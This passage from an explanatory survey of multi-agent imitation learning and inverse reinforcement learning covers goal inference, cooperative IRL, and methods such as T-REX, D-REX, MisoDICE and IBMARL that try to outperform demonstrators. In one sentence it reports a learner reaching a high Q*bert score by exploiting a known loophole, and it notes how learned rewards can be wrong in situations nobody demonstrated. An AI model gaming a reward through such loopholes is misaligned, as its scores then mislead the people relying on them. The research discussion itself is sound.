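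A joint score may also not show which partner is adapting. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeatedly with an artificial partner gradually took over more of the deliveries while the total score stayed flat. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned to keep out of an inflexible agent's way. A good score may therefore be partly due to the person's inferences about the machine. Measures of how the partners worked together can help. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, reports collisions per delivery in a study with 40 people.

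### Inferring a partner's goal during play

The agent that spoiled the tomato soup needed to work out what this particular person was trying to do. If it has a model of how people with different goals behave, it can update its beliefs after every action:

$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}P(a_k\mid s_k,g),$$

where $g$ is a possible goal. Suppose that one person in five wants tomato soup. Such a person steps towards the tomatoes 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. After three steps towards the tomatoes, the probability that the person wants tomato soup has risen from 20% to 83%. (The numbers are made up.)

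The behaviour model $P(a\mid s,g)$ doesn't have to come from inferred or assumed rewards. Carroll and colleagues suggest cloning several people's behaviour and selecting the clone that best fits the current partner. This would also have detected the tomato-lover, as long as the recordings included one. A reward is more useful in a kitchen with no recordings, because a planner can still compute how someone who wants tomatoes would move there.

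Inference based on theory of mind goes further and models how the other agent reasons. Chandra and colleagues describe one such multi-agent method, which infers opponents' reward functions from their past behaviour. The paper on latent intelligence levels, which includes the two drivers who tried to accommodate each other, also treats people as differing in how deeply they reason about others. A driver may brake to be polite or because they expect the other car to push in, and an observer who ignores that expectation will attribute the braking to the wrong motive.

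When a machine takes part in an interaction, its behaviour affects the evidence it gets about its partner's intentions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that observes its own rewards but not its partner's. An inner loop estimates the partner's reward from what the partner did in the latest interactions. An outer loop then changes the learner's behaviour to earn more reward, which produces new interactions to learn from. The learner therefore infers the partner's reward over many rounds of play, not within a single encounter.

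They compared five ways of obtaining the rewards. In each case, they computed both sides' policies from those rewards and scored them with the true ones. The table gives the learner's scores for four of the five. (The other infers both sides' rewards from demonstrations that follow the true ones, and it scored close to the first column.)

| Task | Both rewards known | Interactive method | Assumes a shared reward | Observes reactions only to its initial behaviour |
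|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and simulated human | −20.2 | −21.1 | −54.2 | −101.5 |
| Computer security | −17.0 | −17.4 | −21.7 | −20.1 |
| StarCraft | 19.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Deception game | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 13.1 |

The best score is the one closest to the first column, even if another is higher. In the deception game, the learner that observed only initial reactions scored 13.1, presumably because the opponent computed from its inferred reward played worse than a real opponent would.

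The results show the benefit of continuing to observe a partner who reacts, and the harm of wrongly assuming shared aims. They don't isolate the benefit of inference itself, because all the methods in the last three columns infer rewards. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with access to its own rewards could in principle use ordinary reinforcement learning and treat the partner as part of the environment, but they don't test such a learner when the partner's rewards are unknown. They also used only simulated partners.

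### When the person knows that the machine is learning

In most IRL, demonstrators act as they would if nobody were watching. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced in 2016, instead treats learning as a game between a person and a machine that share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine's later actions also count towards the person's reward, so the person has a reason to teach.

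Suppose a person makes one soup and then a robot makes ten. The person values tomato soup at 2 and onion soup at 1, but having to fetch tomatoes subtracts 1.5 from the value of making tomato soup. The robot already has both ingredients. Someone who considers only the first soup will make onion, because 1 is more than 0.5. People who prefer onion soup will also make onion, so the robot can't tell which soup the person prefers. If it makes onion soup when in doubt, the total value is $1+10\times1=11$. A person who knows that the robot is learning can make tomato soup instead, so that the robot makes it too, for a total of $0.5+10\times2=20.5$.

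The robot has to recognise that the person is teaching. If it took the tomato soup for ordinary behaviour, it would conclude that the person values tomato over onion by at least 1.5, when the true difference is 1. A robot that expects teaching can learn from onion soup too, because anyone who preferred tomatoes would have made the effort to show it. Applied to recordings of taxi drivers or motorway traffic, the same reasoning would mistake ordinary driving for teaching.

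Teaching can therefore also have more than one equilibrium. In this example the reverse code, where tomato-lovers make onion soup and onion-lovers make tomato soup, is also an equilibrium if the robot interprets the soups that way. It is worse on average if both tastes are equally common, but neither type of person gains by switching alone. A machine that learns from a teacher has to use the same convention as the teacher, and a person new to the machine may not have settled on one yet.

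## Can the learner do better than the demonstrators?

Demonstrators may not be good at the task they demonstrate. If the learner controls every agent and matches the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly, each agent repeats its demonstrator's mistakes and gets the same return, because a return is a sum of rewards weighted by that measure. The learner can get a higher return only by departing from the recorded behaviour, and it needs further information or assumptions to tell which departures are improvements.

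### Floors and ceilings

A bound on the value gap is only a floor. If the gap is at most 5, no agent's return is more than 5 below its demonstrator's, but it could be 50 above. A bound on the matching error is also a ceiling. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, and let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. Then

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E))|\le\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert_2.$$

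A small difference in features therefore allows only a small difference in return, in either direction. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's earlier feature-matching method guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator, "but also almost as badly".

In practice a learner never matches its demonstrators exactly, and sometimes the mismatch helps. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained learners with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method on recordings of partly trained simulated robots. On a hopping robot the method scored 2,700, while the best demonstration scored 1,168. On a running robot it scored 85 against the demonstrator's 188. The method does not optimize the true reward, so it can score above or below the demonstrator.

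Inferring a reward doesn't by itself let a learner outperform the demonstrators. By Ho and Ermon's duality result, a learner that infers an unrestricted reward and optimises it in the same environment also matches the demonstrators. The inferred reward encodes their mistakes as preferences. Suppose a cook accidentally burns one soup in ten. With an entropy weight of $\lambda=1$, maximum entropy IRL infers that burning a soup is only $\log 9\approx2.2$ worse than serving it, regardless of how much the diners mind. A learner that optimises this reward with the same entropy bonus will also burn one soup in ten.

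Without the credit for randomness, the learner never burns the soup, because serving it has the higher reward. The imperfect stag hunters gained slightly in the same way when they optimised their fitted rewards. This improvement depends on the demonstrators choosing the better action more often than the worse one.

### Better for whom?

With several agents, "better" can mean a higher return for the team, a higher return for one agent against given partners or opponents, or less for any agent to gain by deviating. These can conflict. Suppose two boats share a fishing ground, with the following catches (boat 1's first):

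| | Boat 2 holds back | Boat 2 fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Boat 1 fishes hard | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the demonstrators hold back, a learner that takes over boat 1 can raise the boat's catch from 3 to 4 by fishing hard, but the total catch falls from 6 to 4. If learned policies run both boats and fish hard, the total falls to 2. Neither boat can then gain by changing its policy alone, whereas each demonstrator could have gained 1 by fishing hard.

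If the demonstrators fish hard, learned policies can triple the total catch by holding back, but each boat can then gain 1 by fishing hard instead. A single learner that held back beside a demonstrator would catch nothing.

Doing well against a particular opponent can also make an agent easier to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a demonstrator who plays each move equally often breaks even against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A learner that always plays paper gains an average of 0.25 per round against this opponent, but loses every round if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

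If the demonstrators are at a Nash equilibrium, a learner that takes one demonstrator's place can't get a higher return against the rest, and the Nash gap is already zero. The team return can still improve, but only if several agents change together, as when both players in a stag hunt switch from hare to stag.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose each agent in a team has one right action, each demonstrator takes it 80% of the time, and the task succeeds only if every agent gets it right. If the mistakes are independent, two demonstrators succeed together 64% of the time and five 33% of the time. Learners that copy the demonstrators exactly, including how often they make mistakes, do no better, but learners that always take their demonstrator's most common action succeed every time.

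A learner can also move part of the way by sampling at a lower *temperature* $\tau$, which means choosing each action with probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is its probability under the copied policy. The success rates are then:

| Agents | Exact copy | Temperature 0.5 | Commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 89% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% | 100% |
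| 10 | 11% | 55% | 100% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show when a learner that imitates several demonstrators can beat the best of them. They assume that each recorded decision is equally likely to come from any demonstrator. A learner that fits the data exactly then reproduces the average of the demonstrators' policies. Its expected reward can't exceed the best demonstrator's, because expected reward is linear in the policy. A learner that always takes the most likely action can do better. This happens, for example, when a single demonstrator acts optimally except for occasional choices made completely at random. It also happens when each member of a group is perfect in some situations and random in the rest, provided that the test covers more than one member's area of expertise.

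Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with language-model-style networks that predict the next move in a chess game. They trained each network on public games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 against a chess engine, but they exceeded their limits only at low temperatures, where a model almost always chooses the most likely move. A model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the data. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, presumably because one blunder can decide a game.

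These ratings measure success against fixed opponents, so they don't show whether a player with such predictable moves would be easy to exploit. Always taking the demonstrators' most common action helps only if their randomness was a mistake. Predictability need not be a weakness in chess, but in rock-paper-scissors, a learner that turned "rock 40% of the time" into "always rock" would lose every round to an opponent who noticed.

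Outperforming the demonstrators by imitating them also requires their mistakes to differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. But if most drivers brake too late at the same junction, always choosing the most common action makes every driver brake too late there.

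In a team, the agents' commonest actions must also fit together. For the robots with the table this works, since both go left more often than right. It fails in the following made-up example, where two robots meet at a doorway:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Goes first | Waits on the left | 30% |
| Goes first | Waits on the right | 25% |
| Waits | Goes first | 45% |

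In the demonstrations, going first is robot 1's most common action. It is also robot 2's, because robot 2's waiting is split between two places. The demonstrators never collide, but robots that each take their own most common action collide every time. A learner can avoid this by choosing the most common *joint* action, in which robot 1 waits and robot 2 goes first, but the robots then need joint control or a shared signal.

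### Pooling specialists

Even without suppressing mistakes, a learner that copies its demonstrators can outperform all of them if each one supplies more of the data in the situations it handles well. Suppose team A serves 10 soups per game in a small kitchen and 4 in a large one, and team B does the reverse, so each averages 7. If 80% of the recordings from each kitchen come from the team that is better there, a learner that copies the recorded mixture averages $0.8\times10+0.2\times4=8.8$.

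This is consistent with the ceiling, because the recordings themselves average 8.8. The copy merely keeps up with a data set that is better than either team. Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0.$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is how well $a$ does in situation $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of recordings of $x$ that come from $a$. Half of the left-hand side is the copy's advantage over the demonstrators' average. In the kitchens this is $\tfrac12\times6\times0.6=1.8$, the difference between 8.8 and 7. The copy can beat both demonstrators only if this advantage is positive, but a positive advantage doesn't guarantee that it will, because one demonstrator may be far better than the average.

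The calculation assumes that both learned cooks follow the same team's style within a game. If two separately cloned cooks choose styles independently, both follow the better team in 64% of games and the worse one in 4%. If mismatched styles produce no soup, the cooks average 6.56, less than either original team.

### Assuming that more is better

Syed and Schapire get past the ceiling with prior knowledge about the reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features and that nobody knows the weights but everybody knows which features are good. A driver, for instance, may care more about progress or more about distance from other cars, but never wants less of either. The learner then looks for

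$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_w\;w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\big),\qquad w_k\ge0,\;\sum_k w_k=1.$$

This is a zero-sum game between a learner, who chooses a policy (possibly a random mixture of several), and an adversary, who chooses the least favourable weights. Its value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy earns at least as much as the demonstrator's, and by the minimax theorem the order of the two choices doesn't matter.

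Suppose that the demonstrator's feature totals are 5 for progress and 5 for distance, and that the learner can choose between two policies:

| Policy | Progress | Distance | Smallest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 4 | −1 |

Policy A beats the demonstrator whatever the weights are. Policy B would earn more than A if progress mattered most, but it could also do worse than the demonstrator, so the method chooses A.

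To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then moves weight towards the features on which this policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. It outputs a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. With enough rounds and recordings, the mixture's return is at least the demonstrator's return plus $v^*$, minus a small error. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

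The learner can guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator because it knows the sign of each feature's weight. If each feature might be good or bad, the learner can list it twice, once with each sign, but the adversary can then penalise any departure from the demonstrator, and $v^*$ drops to zero. A restriction on the reward therefore lets the learner guarantee an improvement only if it makes some departures safe. Syed and Schapire's algorithm can also run without a demonstrator, by setting $\mu(\pi_E)$ to zero, and it then returns the best policy for the least favourable weights.

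Their theory is for a single agent, but it applies directly to a centrally controlled team with one reward. With separate rewards, a coordinator could look for a joint policy that gives every agent more of everything it might want. If the two demonstrators fish hard, a coordinator who knows only that each wants more fish can choose to have both hold back. In the merging game, such a policy may not exist because only one car can go first. Even when a joint policy benefits everyone, agents can still have an incentive to deviate from it, as in the fishing example.

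### Learning from better and worse runs

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal, which is the wrong aim if the behaviour is poor. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, a single-agent method that looks instead for a reward that explains why some runs are better than others. A person ranks the runs, and the method fits a reward network $\hat R$ to the ranking by treating the probability that run $j$ is better than run $i$ as

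$$P(j\succ i)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat R(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i}\hat R(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat R(s)}.$$

If runs with five deliveries rank above runs with three, a reward for each delivery explains the ranking. A planner can then aim for ten deliveries, even though no recorded run contains that many.

Brown and colleagues' method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrations, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking, and ordinary reinforcement learning optimises it. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration on eight of nine simulated tasks, the exception being the video game Pong. In Breakout, D-REX scored 95 and the best demonstration 59. These are the best results from three training runs for each task. In another game, Q*bert, the learner scored 22,544 against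 a best demonstration of 850, but only by exploiting a known loophole.

Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrators' average return when the inferred reward $\hat R$ is a weighted sum of features:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_E)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\lVert R-\hat R\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is how far the demonstrators fall short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of $\pi^*$ and those of the learned policy, and the other term grows with the largest error in the inferred reward in any state. If that error is 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the term is 2. If the demonstrators fall short by 10, the learner is then guaranteed to do better than them as long as $\epsilon_\Phi$ is below 8. The guarantee is harder to get when the demonstrators are already good, and a large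 reward error in one unvisited state is enough to void it.

Other single-agent work uses poor demonstrations to narrow down the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) supplements an optimal demonstrator with others known to be worse by at most a given amount. This excludes some rewards that the optimal demonstrator alone would allow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies reward recovery when every demonstrator is imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates each demonstrator's skill along with the reward. In one of its grid worlds, ordinary IRL mistook the demonstrators' errors for a preference for one corner.

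With several agents, the ranking of runs depends on whose reward is used. In a two-player zero-sum game, the best run for one player is the worst for the other. D-REX's assumption that adding noise makes performance worse fails here, because making both players noisier can't make both worse off. Even for a team, the obvious score can mislead. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) point out in *MisoDICE* that StarCraft units can earn more individual reward by attacking constantly while their team loses the battle.

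MisoDICE learns team behaviour from an unlabelled pool of 200 expert runs and 1,000 poor ones. A large language model compares 2,000 pairs of runs, using information such as the units' health, positions and losses. The method learns a reward from these comparisons, ranks all the runs by it, and puts the best ones in a set $E$. It then looks for a joint policy that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_U),$$

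where $U$ is the whole pool and $\alpha$ is small. The first term pulls the policy towards the selected runs, and the second keeps it close to behaviour for which there is data. In practice this becomes cloning in which each recorded joint action has its own weight, shared by all the agents.

These are the average returns over fifteen StarCraft settings, calculated from the paper's individual results:

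| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 7.3 |
| Cloning the selected runs | 7.6 |
| Cloning, half the weight on the selected runs | 8.5 |
| Learning a reward from the comparisons and optimising it | 8.9 |
| MisoDICE | 9.8 |

Cloning only the selected runs does worse than also giving weight to the whole pool, so the poor runs contain useful information. But MisoDICE is still designed to match the selected runs, not to beat them, though it can do much better than the average of its data. The method that optimises a learned reward is closer to T-REX and could in principle do better than the best runs, but it came second. The table compares only learners, so it doesn't show whether any of them beat the recorded experts.

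There seem to be few clear cases of agents outscoring the demonstrators after training on an inferred multi-agent reward. One reason may be that the true reward is harder to infer when the demonstrators are poor, as Haynam and colleagues and others have found. In the usual benchmarks, the demonstrators have also typically trained on the true reward already, so a learner that nearly matches them, as MA-AIRL did in navigation, has little left to gain. A better test would infer the reward from mediocre runs only, train new agents on the finished reward, and compare them with the best of those runs.

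### Planning again after a change

If the environment changes, the demonstrators' old behaviour may be a poor guide even if it was once optimal. A learner that knows their rewards can plan again. It does better than the demonstrators if it earns more reward than their old policies would in the new environment.

For a single agent with a correct reward, a perfect planner can't do worse than the old policy. With several agents it can, as Braess's paradox shows. Every morning 4,000 drivers take one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes $n/100$ minutes when $n$ drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs $20+45=65$ minutes.

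The city now opens a link that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads. The learner has correctly inferred that every driver wants to save time. These are three things it could do:

| Learner's plan | Average journey |
|---|---|
| Copy the old routes | 65 minutes |
| Compute the new equilibrium | 80 minutes |
| Minimise the total time | 64.7 minutes |

In the new equilibrium, everyone takes both narrow roads, at 40 minutes per road. No driver gains by switching to a wide road, yet every driver is worse off than before. The copied routes are much faster on average, but a driver who ignores them and takes both narrow roads gets home in about 40 minutes in total. So even with a perfectly inferred reward, whether a planner improves on the demonstrators depends on whether it looks for an equilibrium or the best joint policy, and on whether the drivers will follow the result.

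An imitator that can practise after the change may also adapt. In a test by Song and colleagues, plank-carrying walkers trained with MA-GAIL adapted to bumpy ground and earned a reward of 26.57. Cloned walkers earned 1.26 because they kept using too much force for the lighter weights. The test compared two learners, so it doesn't show that MA-GAIL outdid the demonstrators' own policy on the new ground.

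### Adding a known reward

The most direct way to outperform the demonstrators is to give the learner the real reward and use the demonstrations only to help it get started. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) does this for cooperative teams with a method called IBMARL.

Its demonstrations come from an earlier method for one person teaching a whole team. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) let the demonstrator steer one robot at a time while the others follow their current cloned policies. After each round, every robot updates its policy on the demonstrations for that robot. In four simulated tasks, this worked at least as well as cloning coordinated demonstrations of all the robots at once. Mattson and colleagues suggest that the clumsy partners help because they create situations where the demonstrator has to show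 how to recover from errors. They still treat the demonstrator's performance as a limit that imitation typically doesn't exceed.

IBMARL freezes these clones and trains a second policy for every robot by reinforcement learning. At each step, both of a robot's policies propose an action. Three robots therefore have eight possible combinations, and a set of value networks, the critics, estimates which will earn the most. The team can thus follow the clone for one robot and the new policy for another. The training loss for the new policies $\pi$ is

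$$-Q(o,\pi(o))+\alpha\,\hat Q\,g(o)\,\lVert\pi(o)-\mu(o)\rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is what the robots observe, $Q$ is the critics' estimate of the team's return, $\hat Q$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\mu$ is the cloned policy. The gate $g(o)$ is near 1 where the critics clearly prefer the clone's action and near 0 where they clearly prefer the new policy's. Imitation therefore fades wherever the learner has found something better. After training, each robot runs its new policy alone.

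The four tasks are the same as in R2BC. In Navigation, three robots go to their own goals. In Buzzwire, two robots guide a ball through a narrow corridor. Balance requires three robots to lift a package on a beam, and Transport requires three to push a package to a goal. The average final scores, where higher is better, were:

| Method | Navigation | Buzzwire | Balance | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
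| Demonstrator | −17.9 | −71.2 | 0.372 | 37.2 |
| Clone | −48.7 | −137.5 | 0.287 | 15.7 |
| Reward without demonstrations | −43.9 | −194.6 | 0.001 | −0.05 |
| IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 0.423 | 21.3 |

IBMARL beat the demonstrator on Buzzwire and Balance. Its lead on Buzzwire is small compared with the standard errors, which are 0.7 for IBMARL and 1.4 for the demonstrator. The result for Balance is more convincing, as the demonstrator succeeded in only 37% of attempts and IBMARL in 42%.

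Reinforcement learning without demonstrations made almost no progress on the last three tasks, because random actions hardly ever earned a reward. The robots learned from the demonstrations where to find rewards, and then used those rewards to improve. But a learner doesn't always outperform even a weak demonstrator. The Transport demonstrator delivered the package in only 28% of its attempts, yet the clone scored less than half as high, and IBMARL made up only part of the difference.

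In a further test on Buzzwire, one of the researchers steered the robots with a gamepad for 24 episodes, 13 of which reached the goal. A policy cloned from these episodes scored −143.4. IBMARL raised this to −87.7, a large improvement on imitation but still below the scripted demonstrator's −71.2.

All four tasks are cooperative, so the results measure team return, not robustness to deviation. They also depend on knowing the reward. Zhang, Mattson and Brown suggest that a reward learned from people's preferences could replace the known one. The critics would then assign high values to whatever the learned reward scores highly, even where that score is wrong in situations that nobody has demonstrated.
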